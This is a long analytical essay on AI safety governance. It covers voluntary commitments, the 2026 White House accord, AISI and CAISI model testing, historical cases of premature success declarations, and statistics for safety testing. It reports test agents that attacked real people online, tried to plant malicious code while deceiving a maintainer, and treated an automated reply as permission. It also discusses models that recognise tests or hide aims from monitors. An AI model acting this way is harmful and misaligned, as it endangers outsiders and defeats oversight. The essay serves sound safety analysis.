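Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A serious argument for this change is that a careful developer that pauses alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But a pause pledge matters most when the race is close, because that is when a company is most tempted to continue. A count of signatories would not have shown the change, since Anthropic was still a Seoul signatory and still had a published framework.

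Adopting a policy doesn't guarantee that staff will follow it well. David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He resigned in the autumn of 2026. In an essay quoted at length in Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, he argues that the industry's problem lies in its culture, at a deeper level than rules or laws. As far as he knows, none of his colleagues had experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. His account covers only one company, but he probably knew its written commitments as well as anyone.

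Developers also sometimes show restraint without a government asking for it. News that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra came out on 28 September 2026, a day before the company signed a new accord at the White House.

### The White House accord of September 2026

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page accord on 29 September. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator that assesses them independently, and a board committee that oversees the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force or penalties, and no federal agency supervises it.

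The original text also had no deadlines, according to The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). The government and the six companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for controls that keep its models out of systems they should not enter. The News International adds that the companies must draft plans for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the same date. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then as well, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). (This CNA is a Singaporean news outlet, not the defence research organisation.)

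After two months, the accord had mainly produced a timetable. Neither report of the meeting names an auditor, but the companies still had four weeks to hire one, so this was not yet a failure.

Even if all six companies hire auditors on time, the number that have done so could become another misleading indicator of safety. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep its promise by giving a demanding auditor wide access, or by paying the firm that designed its controls to examine a few of them. Desai runs a business that sells such assessments and might gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined. Mondaq also notes that the accord sets no detailed standards for what an auditor must test.

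The scope of an audit matters as much as the auditor's independence. If an auditor examines only a company's defences against hacking, its report could be accurate and still contain no evidence about the controls on biological risks. Similarly, the IAEA's accounts of Iraq's declared uranium were correct but could not show that the declaration was complete.

At the December meeting, the task force and the companies also repeated the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, the mathematics that protects private data. The assessment is carefully worded and may well be right. But companies with an interest in calming the public helped present it, and none of the accord's external checks was due yet.

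### What the institutes test, and when

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have technical staff who test models directly, so their findings are much better evidence than a signed safety commitment. How much a completed test should reassure the public depends on what the institutes tested and on what terms.

| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) |
|---|---|---|
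| Basis for early access | Voluntary cooperation | Voluntary agreements |
| Models in published tests include | OpenAI's o1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra; several Claude models; Chinese open models | o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Chinese model Kimi K3, jointly with AISI; OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent |
| Access | Some models before release, with some safety filters off | Early access to ChatGPT Agent, then attacks on the released product |
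| Main risks | Hacking, chemical and biological misuse, misalignment, persuasion | Hacking, chemical and biological misuse, product security |
| Power to stop a release | None | None under the voluntary agreements |

Rost considers the last row AISI's clearest failure. The institute cannot compel a developer to disclose anything, change a model or delay its release, and a developer can stop cooperating at any time. Rost also writes that the United States has withdrawn from joint testing commitments. That account is incomplete, since AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026.

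Outsiders can't work out what share of important models the institutes have tested. No title or summary in AISI's list of publications from February 2024 to October 2026 names a model from Google, Meta or xAI. AISI has a research partnership with Google DeepMind, so it may have tested Google's models without publishing the results, or included them in a study of several unnamed models. A developer may also have refused access. According to Rost, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when that happens.

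Because access is voluntary, developers also decide how long testers get, which can determine what they find. In a test that AISI published in December 2026, GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to break into a simulated company network. If AISI had stopped each run after a day, it would have missed at least half of the model's successes. AISI had already reported that measured capability changes when agents are allowed to use more computing power.

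The results of pre-release tests have often become public only after the model's release. AISI published its joint test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released the model, and its joint test of o1 about two weeks after OpenAI released that model. Customers therefore could not consult the results when the models came out, though the developers may have used them before then.

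In the United States, Trump signed an order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary system for government review of leading models before their release, less than two weeks after he had postponed a ceremony for a similar policy (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order*). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) interprets the September accord as a step in the other direction, towards what the president called "self-policing". Officials also discussed rules for frontier models with the companies in August but did not make them public (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*), so outsiders cannot judge whether a model has met them.

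### A British test that reached real people

AISI's own testing caused one of the incidents of summer 2026. AISI's August *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking exercises on simulated networks. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and deceive a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

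Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none, but this is weak evidence of safety because they averaged only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved in 28% of its runs would still have a 5% chance of completing nine without misbehaving.

The figure for Mythos 5 is also hard to interpret. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used messages and accounts that an earlier one had left online. The nine runs were therefore not independent evidence of the same tendency.

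The test conditions made misconduct more likely. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against other people. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise within its limits. The mistake only partly explains the misconduct, because agents sometimes misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such conduct is in other settings.

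The incident is evidence both for and against relying on government tests. AISI exposed a severe form of misconduct that Anthropic's audits had missed, and then published an unusually frank account of it. But the agents had been acting on the live internet since 25 July, and AISI noticed only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. It had no system for watching the tests as they ran, even though it had reported on 21 July that models cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

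AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alarm. It admits that it accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It has since tightened its controls on internet access and begun to introduce live monitoring, and it planned an outside review by METR.

### The finding on GPT-6 Astra

AISI's next major result came from testing GPT-6 Astra before release, again with the cyber classifiers off, to see whether the model would attack software outside the scope of a security exercise. The test was a simulation, so no agent could reach a real target. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a *supply-chain attack*, which tampers with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

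Unclear instructions do not fully explain the result. Even after AISI rewrote them to specify that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor who answered "no" might have prevented some of these attacks.

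AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have detected signs of a simulation, which could have made its behavior more reckless or more careful. The 29.2% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often customers would see such attacks, especially as OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block them. The comparison between models is more informative because they faced similar conditions.

Whether Astra or Sol looks safer depends on the test. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes another simulation, covering 54,218 tasks, in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct and Sol received 73. That result suggests that Astra, the newer model, is safer, while AISI's test suggests the opposite. Both results could be right about the situations they cover. If an institute publishes only a single "tested" label for a model,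 readers can't see this disagreement.

AISI published its own account on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began rolling out Astra. OpenAI presumably knew the result earlier, and it had safeguards in place, so the release was not necessarily reckless. But the test could affect the release only if OpenAI chose to act on the result.

AISI says information from earlier incidents helped it assess the model. It also acknowledges that testers need to spot failures that no previous model has shown, and calls this an "urgent and open technical question".

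### What agreements and tests can achieve

The best argument for testing is that it finds faults developers can fix. In July 2025, CAISI examined OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can operate websites on a user's behalf. It found two new security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer systems available to the agent and impersonate the user on other sites. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI at first thought the product's other defences made the flaws useless to attackers, but further work produced an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI wanted to promote the partnership, but it also admitted that outsiders had found serious faults in a released product.

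Tests can also help people other than developers. The December result came from tests on a well-defended network that AISI had built without planting a way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 runs rule out a success rate below about 78% at 95% confidence. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to review their risk assessments.

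The result applies to a narrow setting. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats: the models' safeguards were off, no security team defended the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But this time AISI ran the tests without internet access.

Even so, officials who want to use AISI's work as reassurance need to cite its results, some of which, like this one, are alarming.

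Commitments have a weaker record, but they can make later laws easier to adopt. The 2023 signatories said they intended to keep their promises until regulations covered the same issues. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody withdrew the commitments, even after the government rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, which was binding. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington was considering giving the 2026 accord legal force. If that happened, companies that had already hired auditors and formed board committees would find a legal requirement easier to accept.

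Commitments can also delay legislation if politicians treat the signing as the solution. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had met them, and suggest that companies report publicly on their actions six months after signing. Legislators could then check whether companies had kept a commitment before deciding whether to make it compulsory.

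### What binding rules let outsiders check

Compliance with a rule can be hard to verify even when the rule is legally binding. Under the European Union's AI Act, authorities can order companies to withdraw systems that break the rules, a power that AISI lacks and the accord does not provide. But the Act relies heavily on companies to assess their own high-risk systems, and Rost notes that it requires an independent assessment only for biometric identification, such as face recognition. Civil society groups lack the data and documents they need to audit such systems themselves.

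The Act allows more outside scrutiny of general-purpose models, which include the ones AISI tests. Article 92 lets the EU's AI Office evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts and demand access. Enforcement elsewhere has been slow. By early 2025, only three of the 27 member states had designated both national authorities the Act requires, and the EU has since postponed some of the Act's main obligations.

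California's SB 53 takes a narrower approach, requiring developers of frontier models to report certain incidents but giving the state no authority over the models' release. Officials no longer have to rely on developers' willingness to disclose what they know, but developers can only report incidents they have noticed. Anthropic did not discover its January attack until August, so no reporting requirement could have revealed it in the spring.

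The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI by early 2025. Before authorising a device, its reviewers must see evidence that it is safe and effective, and they can refuse. The number of authorised devices is therefore more informative than the number of models AISI has tested, because it reflects judgements about the devices and not only the fact that they were tested. The FDA can also recall a device later, although by then it depends largely on manufacturers to report problems. Most authorised devices are narrow systems whose performance reviewers can still assess. According to Rost, the FDA has not authorised any that use generative AI.

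## What the cases share and where they differ

The people in charge clearly declared success in only two of the seven cases, Sri Lanka's malaria campaign and the Space Shuttle. The American command in Vietnam came close. The other four cases are warnings about indicators that people could mistake for proof of safety. Nobody in authority has yet declared AI safe on the grounds that companies signed a commitment or an institute finished its tests.

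| Case | End state nobody could see | Proxy | Who declared success | What changed as a result | How the error surfaced | How long it took | Could anyone repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria in Sri Lanka, 1963 | Malaria would stay away without spraying | Very low case counts | Health officials, by ending most spraying | Spray teams disbanded | Rising counts, then an epidemic | About four years | Yes, but elimination took until 2012 |
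| Space Shuttle, 1982 | Routine flight would be safe | Four safe flights | President Reagan and NASA | More flights, larger crews, passengers | Loss of Challenger | Three and a half years | The joint, yes; the seven deaths, no |
| Vietnam, 1967 | The enemy was running out of men or will | Body counts and hamlet grades | Nearly: General Westmoreland said the end was coming into view | Public hopes rose; no stand-down | Tet offensive | Ten weeks | Not easily, since the public had stopped believing good news |
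| Iraq, 1990 | Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme | Declared material accounted for | No declaration; the IAEA vouched only for declared material | Nothing | Wider inspections after a war | About seven months after the count | Yes; the IAEA oversaw the destruction of the plants |
| Alignment scores, 2025–26 | Models would behave well even when nobody could check them | Audit scores | No declaration; one researcher came close | He left his safety job | Still open | Still open | Unknown |
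| AI incidents, 2026 | Agents were not attacking outsiders | No public reports | No declaration | Nothing known | A victim's alarm, then developers' searches | Days to seven months | Mostly, as far as anyone knows |
| Commitments and government tests | Leading models were safe enough to release | Signatures and counts of tested models | No declaration | Nothing known | No single error | Not applicable | Terms can still be tightened |

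The table leaves out the 2003 inspections in Iraq, where the American government made the opposite mistake and rejected an all-clear that was right.

### Four patterns that only partly hold

A declaration does the most damage when it leads people to stop the work that produced the good reading, as it did in Sri Lanka. This has happened repeatedly with malaria. Officials in Swaziland stopped considering it a public health problem in the 1950s, and the control programme had shrunk from 36 staff to seven by the end of the 1960s. Epidemics with thousands of cases followed, according to Cohen and colleagues. They reviewed 75 resurgences, of which published accounts attributed 17 at least partly to a deliberate halt to control work and 32 to complacency or poor execution. *The central role of national programme management*, a comparison of nine malaria programmes, attributes resurgences in Mauritius,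 Turkey and Turkmenistan mostly to cuts in money or staff after these countries had eliminated malaria or nearly done so.

Outside malaria, the pattern of scaling back after declaring success is weaker. NASA spread its staff more thinly after 1982, but the joint whose failure destroyed Challenger had been faulty from the start. American troops stayed in Vietnam, and inspectors kept to their usual timetable in Iraq. In the three AI cases, the only clear example of scaling back is one researcher's departure.

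Some of those who declared success stood to gain from it, but self-interest doesn't explain every case. NASA wanted a space station and commercial customers, President Johnson needed good news from Vietnam, and AI companies sell the models they assess. Sri Lanka's officials did free up money and staff, but they were following WHO's plan, and the IAEA had little to gain from its statement about Iraq beyond its reputation. Jan Leike works for a company that would benefit from a claim that alignment is solved, and he argued against it. An interest in declaring success is a good reason to check the evidence, but it doesn't show that the declaration is wrong.

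In Sri Lanka and at NASA, detection of failures weakened as confidence grew. Fewer people looked for malaria, and NASA stopped collecting some test data once it had certified a component. In Vietnam, the hamlet survey continued and recorded the damage from Tet, while in Iraq detection had been poor all along. The AI evidence is mixed. During training, one OpenAI model became much more likely to recognise tests, but Anthropic reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5. Monitoring for incidents improved in 2026, which is partly why so many came to light.

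People often learned of their mistake from an outside event, such as an accident, an offensive, a war or a call from a hacked company. Sri Lanka is the main exception, because its own malaria count rose every year from 1965 and officials were slow to act on it. NASA also had a warning from its own eroded O-rings. Sometimes an outside event was necessary only because people had explained away an earlier signal. Anthropic found its incidents in its own files, though only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests.

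### Differences that matter for the remedy

Some proxies mislead because people game them, and others because people misread them. The campaign that eradicated smallpox had both problems. *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter in a history written largely by the campaign's leaders, recounts that before 1967 officials measured progress mainly by the number of vaccinations. Several countries reported with satisfaction that they had vaccinated at least half their population each year, yet smallpox remained common because the vaccine was poor and supervision was lacking. Like a count of tested AI models, the number of vaccinations measured activity. The campaign solved this by judging progress by the number of smallpox cases instead.

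Local officials then had a reason to manipulate the new measure. In parts of India, a health officer who reported a case could be punished with a transfer, because superiors took the case as proof of careless vaccination. The better indicator had solved the first problem, but solving this one required changing people's incentives to report honestly. *The Certification of Eradication*, another chapter, explains how a cash reward for reporting cases helped. If an officer suppressed a report, junior staff who wanted the money went around him.

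The cases also differ in whether the hazard responds to being measured. An O-ring seals the same whether or not an engineer plans to inspect it, but Iraq moved equipment away from inspectors, and North Vietnam could limit its losses by choosing when to fight. Each repeated test of a passive hazard adds evidence, at least if conditions vary, while an opponent who knows where inspectors will look can pass the same test indefinitely. AI models could belong in either group, depending on whether they recognise a test, and testers may not know which.

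Finally, some errors allow a second attempt. Sri Lanka eliminated malaria on its second try, NASA redesigned the joint, and the IAEA obtained wider powers. Developers could also investigate and change their models after the AI incidents of 2026. An AI catastrophe that killed most people, or permanently took control away from them, would not allow a second attempt. Past recoveries are weak evidence about such a catastrophe, because we could only have observed them in a world where one hadn't happened.

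### Were the cases picked because they failed?

The cases here are all declarations of success that went wrong, so they don't show how often such declarations fail. A selection like this would make declarations of success look foolish even if most were correct.

Malaria comes closest to providing one. It resurged in only four of 50 countries that had eliminated it, and Smith and colleagues add that two of those four have since become malaria-free again. By January 2024, WHO had certified 43 countries and one territory, according to *Situational analysis of malaria in Cabo Verde*. These figures are encouraging about elimination, but they do not give the failure rate of declarations, because the 50 successes leave out cases like Sri Lanka's in the 1960s, when a country stood down just short of elimination.

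Failures alone also cannot show which of their features did the harm, because successful declarations may share them. Smallpox provides a useful comparison.

### Smallpox, a declaration that held

The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977. On 8 May 1980, all 155 WHO member states accepted that the world was free of the disease, and the declaration has held.

WHO's experts had defined an end state they could check, which was an end to smallpox illness from natural transmission. They did not require the destruction of every laboratory's stock of the virus, which nobody could have verified. Those stocks remained a danger, and in 1978 an outbreak in Birmingham, England, was linked to a university laboratory that worked with the virus.

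Before certifying a region, WHO waited at least two years after the region's last known case and required surveillance that could have found any others. The two-year wait was initially arbitrary, but experience supported it. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, staff discovered outbreaks 10 to 34 weeks after they thought transmission had stopped, well within the two-year wait.

A longer wait can make up for weaker surveillance. Suppose that staff find half of all hidden outbreaks within 20 weeks, half of the remainder in the next 20, and so on. The chance that an outbreak stays hidden for two years is then 0.5^(104/20), or about 3%. If weaker surveillance means that each halving takes a year, the chance is 25% after two years but less than 2% after six. WHO used similar reasoning in western Africa, where surveillance had declined but nobody had seen smallpox for six years.

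WHO also tested the searchers, with separate teams revisiting up to 10% of the searched places each month. In areas where the more severe form of smallpox had occurred, surveyors looked for facial scars in children up to age 15. Some of the older children should have had scars from earlier epidemics, so a team that found none had probably not looked properly. Scars on a child born after the last known case would have revealed hidden transmission. Surveys in 39 African and Asian countries found no child who had caught smallpox after the last reported case.

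Because WHO had an interest in success, it gave the final assessment to outside experts. Indonesia's commission included members from Australia and Malaysia, which would have been at risk if smallpox had persisted in Indonesia. Both were sceptical at first, and one had recently heard rumours of cases in Sumatra. A senior Indonesian health official told the commission to "go anywhere, with anyone, and make any inquiries".

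The process had faults. A Brazilian health official chaired the first commission, for South America, although Brazil was the main country under review, and the commission examined the records superficially. Its conclusion proved correct partly by luck. It also recommended that routine vaccination continue, so a mistake would have done less harm. Independent assessors also depend partly on what their hosts choose to write down. *International Health and the Limits of its Global Influence* argues that Bhutan's certification papers were deliberately vague about the country's history of smallpox, to convince the assessors that there was nothing to worry about.

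As in the failures, those who declared smallpox eradicated had something to gain, and the declaration led to a large reduction in precautions. At the end of 1980, 52 countries still had routine vaccination programmes, and by the end of 1984 none did. The important difference seems to be that WHO kept looking for cases. *Post-Eradication Operations* reports that 131 rumours of smallpox reached WHO headquarters between 1980 and 1986. Investigators found that all were false, and most were chickenpox, measles, other skin diseases or mistaken news reports. WHO also kept enough vaccine for about 300 million people.

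One success cannot prove that continued surveillance caused it, and smallpox was an unusually favourable case. *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* lists some of the reasons: the virus infected only people, could not lie dormant in them and caused an illness that was easy to recognise. Once the last chain of infection ended, stopping vaccination could not by itself bring smallpox back, whereas malaria could return to Sri Lanka from a few remaining or imported cases. A dangerous tendency in an AI model might also stay hidden until conditions changed. If so, two years without a detected case would be much weaker evidence of safety than they were for smallpox.

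### The cost of never declaring success

Waiting to declare success can also be harmful and expensive, which critics of premature declarations can overlook. Whether to declare depends on weighing the harm and expense of waiting against those of being wrong. In 1968, protection against smallpox cost the United States about $150 million, including lost work. The country gave about 14.2 million vaccinations that year, and complications killed nine people and permanently disabled four. The whole global eradication programme cost roughly $300 million over 13 years, about twice the US figure for that single year.

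The United States ended routine vaccination before the global declaration, so these figures show what a precaution can cost but don't measure the cost of WHO's caution. Many other countries did wait, and when they ended vaccination and closed smallpox wards, they freed staff and buildings for other patients. The precautions that WHO kept were much cheaper. Storing and testing its vaccine reserve cost about $24,000 a year.

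For AI, refusal could also mean giving up benefits. If the FDA had demanded proof that no AI medical device could fail, patients would have none of those it has authorised. A regulator can authorise a device for a particular use without declaring that AI in general is safe.

A warning that never ends can also lose credibility. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States introduced a five-level, colour-coded scale of terrorist threat. Between 2002 and 2006, the government changed the level 17 times but never lowered it to either of the bottom two, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel to Homeland Security*. A task force later wrote that "the escalators need to run both ways", in a report quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Terror probe*. It recommended lowering any raised alert within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it.

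According to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009), the task force's co-chair said the color-coded alert system worked reasonably well for emergency services but was poor at giving the public useful and credible information. *DHS to Scrap Color Code Terror Alerts by April* (Thomas and Ryan, 2011) reported in January 2011 that the government would replace the system. The permanently raised level was probably only one reason the public distrusted it, since the task force also wanted alerts to name the places under threat and tell people what to do.

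## Rules for declaring success, and for taking the declaration back

A planner who never declares success keeps paying for precautions, as the United States did with routine smallpox vaccination, but declaring success too early may do far more harm. The planner therefore has to decide how much confidence a declaration needs, then check whether the evidence justifies that much confidence.

### How sure is sure enough

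Let p be the probability that a system is safe, C the cost of declaring it safe when it isn't, and D the cost of waiting when it is. Declaring has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, because it does harm only if the system is unsafe. Waiting has an expected cost of p × D, because it wastes something only if the system is safe. Declaring is the better choice when (1 − p) × C is less than p × D, which rearranges to:

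p > C/(C + D)

If a false declaration would do 99 times as much harm as a needless wait, the planner should declare success only when the probability of real success is above 99%. If a false declaration would do four times as much harm, 80% is enough. For a catastrophe a million times as harmful as the wait, the threshold would be about 99.9999%, and no existing test of an AI model could support that much confidence.

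People will disagree about how much harm a false declaration would do and how much would be lost by waiting, partly because they bear different shares of each. A company that delays a model loses the sales itself, but if the model causes a disaster, most of the harm falls on others. Suppose a false declaration would do 99 times as much harm as waiting, and the company would bear all of the loss from waiting but only a tenth of the harm from a false declaration. Its own threshold for declaring success would be about 91% confidence instead of 99%, so its managers could do the calculation honestly and still declare too early.

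The formula also assumes that waiting is useful. If more time would produce neither better evidence nor better protection, the alternative to declaring success is giving up the system, which makes D much larger. A planner can also lower C by making a narrower claim, for example that a model is safe for summarising documents when it has no internet access.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, similarly argues, without using the formula, that standards of evidence should become stricter as the possible failures become more severe and harder to reverse. Commercial aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Navaie declines to set such a number for AI because researchers have no accident statistics to calculate it from and no settled list of ways AI can fail. That is a good reason to distrust very precise estimates of p.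 But a planner who declares success has implicitly judged that p is high enough, and the formula at least makes that judgement explicit.

### Fixing the criteria before the results come in

Before testing begins, planners should write down which results would justify declaring success and which would rule it out. NASA instead relaxed its definition of turbine blade failure after cracks appeared in the blades.

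A recent assessment of OpenAI's models shows what refutable criteria can look like. In November 2026 the company signed agreements with four outside assessors. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims about subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
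- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

One confirmed attempt during internal use would refute the third claim, but hardly any single result would refute the claim that a model is "aligned". The other claims still need numbers, because a phrase like "could detect" might mean in half of all cases or in 99%.

Early criteria can turn out to be wrong, and a planner who refuses to change them may block a safe system or approve a dangerous one. One solution is to let planners tighten a criterion at any time but loosen it only for systems they have not yet tested. Criteria can also measure the wrong thing, even if planners never change them. For example, WHO set precise numerical limits for ending malaria spraying, but those limits described malaria while spraying continued, not after it stopped.

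The most common failure may be agreeing on a test without setting a pass mark. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies agree on successive limits on their models' capabilities, and show that their safeguards are adequate before exceeding each one. The proposal doesn't specify the first limit or how a company would pass the check, as *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out, so a company can't fail the check until someone settles both.

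### Planting faults to measure detection power

Testers can estimate how well a test detects faults by planting some. Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, proposes a standard collection of models with hidden flaws. Researchers would judge an auditing tool by how much it helped AI auditors find those flaws. AI auditors suit this purpose because researchers can repeat the exercise with a fresh copy that doesn't know the answer, while a human auditor can do it only once.

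A test would have to find about 60 planted faults without missing any to show, by the rule of three, that unsafe systems pass it no more than 5% of the time. Marks estimates that one well-known model with a hidden objective took 8 to 12 staff-months to build, and that he could now make a similar one in 1.5 to 3. At that newer rate, 60 such models would take one person 7.5 to 15 years. A large AI company could easily staff that work. The test would need more than 60 faults if many were variations on one design, since they would not be independent.

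Realism is a bigger problem than money. In a comment on the proposal, Ryan Greenblatt says his largest concern is that planted faults will differ from the ones he most fears. Today's models are bad at keeping secrets, so testers can often expose a planted aim by provoking the model. Greenblatt does not expect this to work on the systems that worry him most. A test could therefore find every planted fault and still be unlikely to catch a capable model that was hiding its aims.

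Fabien Roger, another commenter, expects a given method to find a particular planted fault nearly always or nearly never. If he is right, an average detection rate of 50% may mean that the method reliably catches half the kinds of fault and misses the rest. The planner should then give more weight to the list of faults the method missed than to the average.

Richard Ngo objects to organising research around such a score. He argues that bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people, and that young researchers should try to understand misalignment instead of optimising somebody else's proxy. Marks agrees about bad metrics but thinks this one could be good. Ngo's objection applies more strongly to using the score to steer a whole field than to using it to estimate how much one test misses. Even for such an estimate, testers should keep some planted faults secret, or toolmakers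 will learn to find the familiar ones.

### Keeping some measures out of training

Training on a safety test may make models safer, but it also makes the test less informative. An assessor can use Bayes' rule to weigh these effects. Suppose that 70% of a developer's models would be safe without such training, and that training on the test raises this to 85% but also teaches every unsafe model to pass. The assessor then learns nothing from a pass, so their confidence that a model is safe stays at 85%.

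If the developer had kept the test out of training, a system that passed the weak test described earlier would have had a 79% chance of being safe, and one that passed the strong test would have had a 98% chance. The difference arises because 60% of unsafe systems pass the weak test and only 5% pass the strong one. In this example, the developer should train on the weak test and keep the strong one out of training.

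OpenAI has proposed a rule of this kind for models' written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of bad intentions. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the rule would keep automated graders from seeing this reasoning during training. A model would then get no direct reward for making its reasoning look innocent.

Developers who reserve a test leave some faults uncorrected, at least until they find them by other means. They can also make the test less reliable by using it repeatedly. Suppose a training method produces only unsafe models, each with a 5% chance of passing the strong test. If a developer trains ten versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. An assessor who sees only the version that passed, but knows about the ten attempts, should be about 85% confident in it, not 98%. Developers should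 therefore report how many versions they tried.

Test questions can also leak into training by accident. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that OpenAI found several standard benchmarks in GPT-4's training data.

### Combining tests that share errors

Planners rarely rely on a single test, but passing several can be much weaker evidence than it seems. The table starts from 70% confidence and uses the same two tests, each of which safe systems pass 95% of the time.

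| Tests passed | Safe systems that pass them all | Unsafe systems that pass them all | Confidence after the passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weak test | 95% | 60% | 79% |
| Three weak tests, independent errors | 86% | 22% | 90% |
| Three weak tests, identical errors | 95% | 60% | 79% |
| Nine weak tests, independent errors | 63% | 1% | 99.3% |
| One strong test | 95% | 5% | 98% |
| Two strong tests, independent errors | 90% | 0.25% | 99.9% |
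| Two strong tests, identical errors | 95% | 5% | 98% |

If an unsafe system has a 60% chance of passing each of three independent weak tests, it has about a 22% chance of passing all three (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). If the tests share all their errors, an unsafe system that passes one also passes the others, so the second and third tests add no information. Real tests usually fall between these extremes. If the weak tests gave identical results half the time and independent results otherwise, three passes would justify about 84% confidence that the system is safe.

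Using stronger tests works better than adding more weak ones. Reaching a 99% threshold takes nine independent weak tests, which together would reject more than a third of safe systems, while two independent strong tests reach 99.9% and reject only about a tenth. But even strong tests fall short of 99% if they miss the same unsafe systems.

If a developer's tests all share a blind spot, passing more of them can raise confidence only so far. Suppose that 5% of unsafe systems can fool every test, perhaps because they recognise all of them. A developer who starts out 70% confident that a system is safe could then never justify more than about 98% confidence, however many tests it passes. Reaching 99% would require a different kind of test that cuts the blind spot to about 2.4%.

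In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI (2026) apply this concern to plans for AI agents to do alignment research. In the plan they criticise, each generation of agents helps produce an overall safety assessment of the next, which estimates the probability that the new model is not secretly pursuing its own aims. They argue that this assessment could be "compelling but catastrophically misleading" even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

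One argument starts from tasks described as hard to supervise, in which success has no clear definition and human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed model reveals about a much more capable one. Another is combining evidence from many studies. Ten papers might each offer sound evidence that a model is safe, yet all depend on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten fail. An assessor who counted them as independent would be far too confident, even if the uncertainty stated in each paper was correct.

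Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human researchers make these mistakes too, but they expect the mistakes to be worse when AI does the research. Copies of one model share training and blind spots. Training on human approval tends to leave the errors that human reviewers don't notice. Agents can also produce more papers than anyone has time to read, make mistakes that no person would make, and eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow.

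Physicists believed for decades in an ether that carried light, and later experiments corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't count on similar correction, because the experiment that exposes an overconfident safety assessment may be the release of a dangerous model.

Optimists can reply, as Leike does, that people can still check the work of a system about as good as they are. They can also point to the real gains that automated research has already produced, as in Chen and colleagues' study. Others, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expect training on tasks with checkable answers to improve performance on tasks without them.

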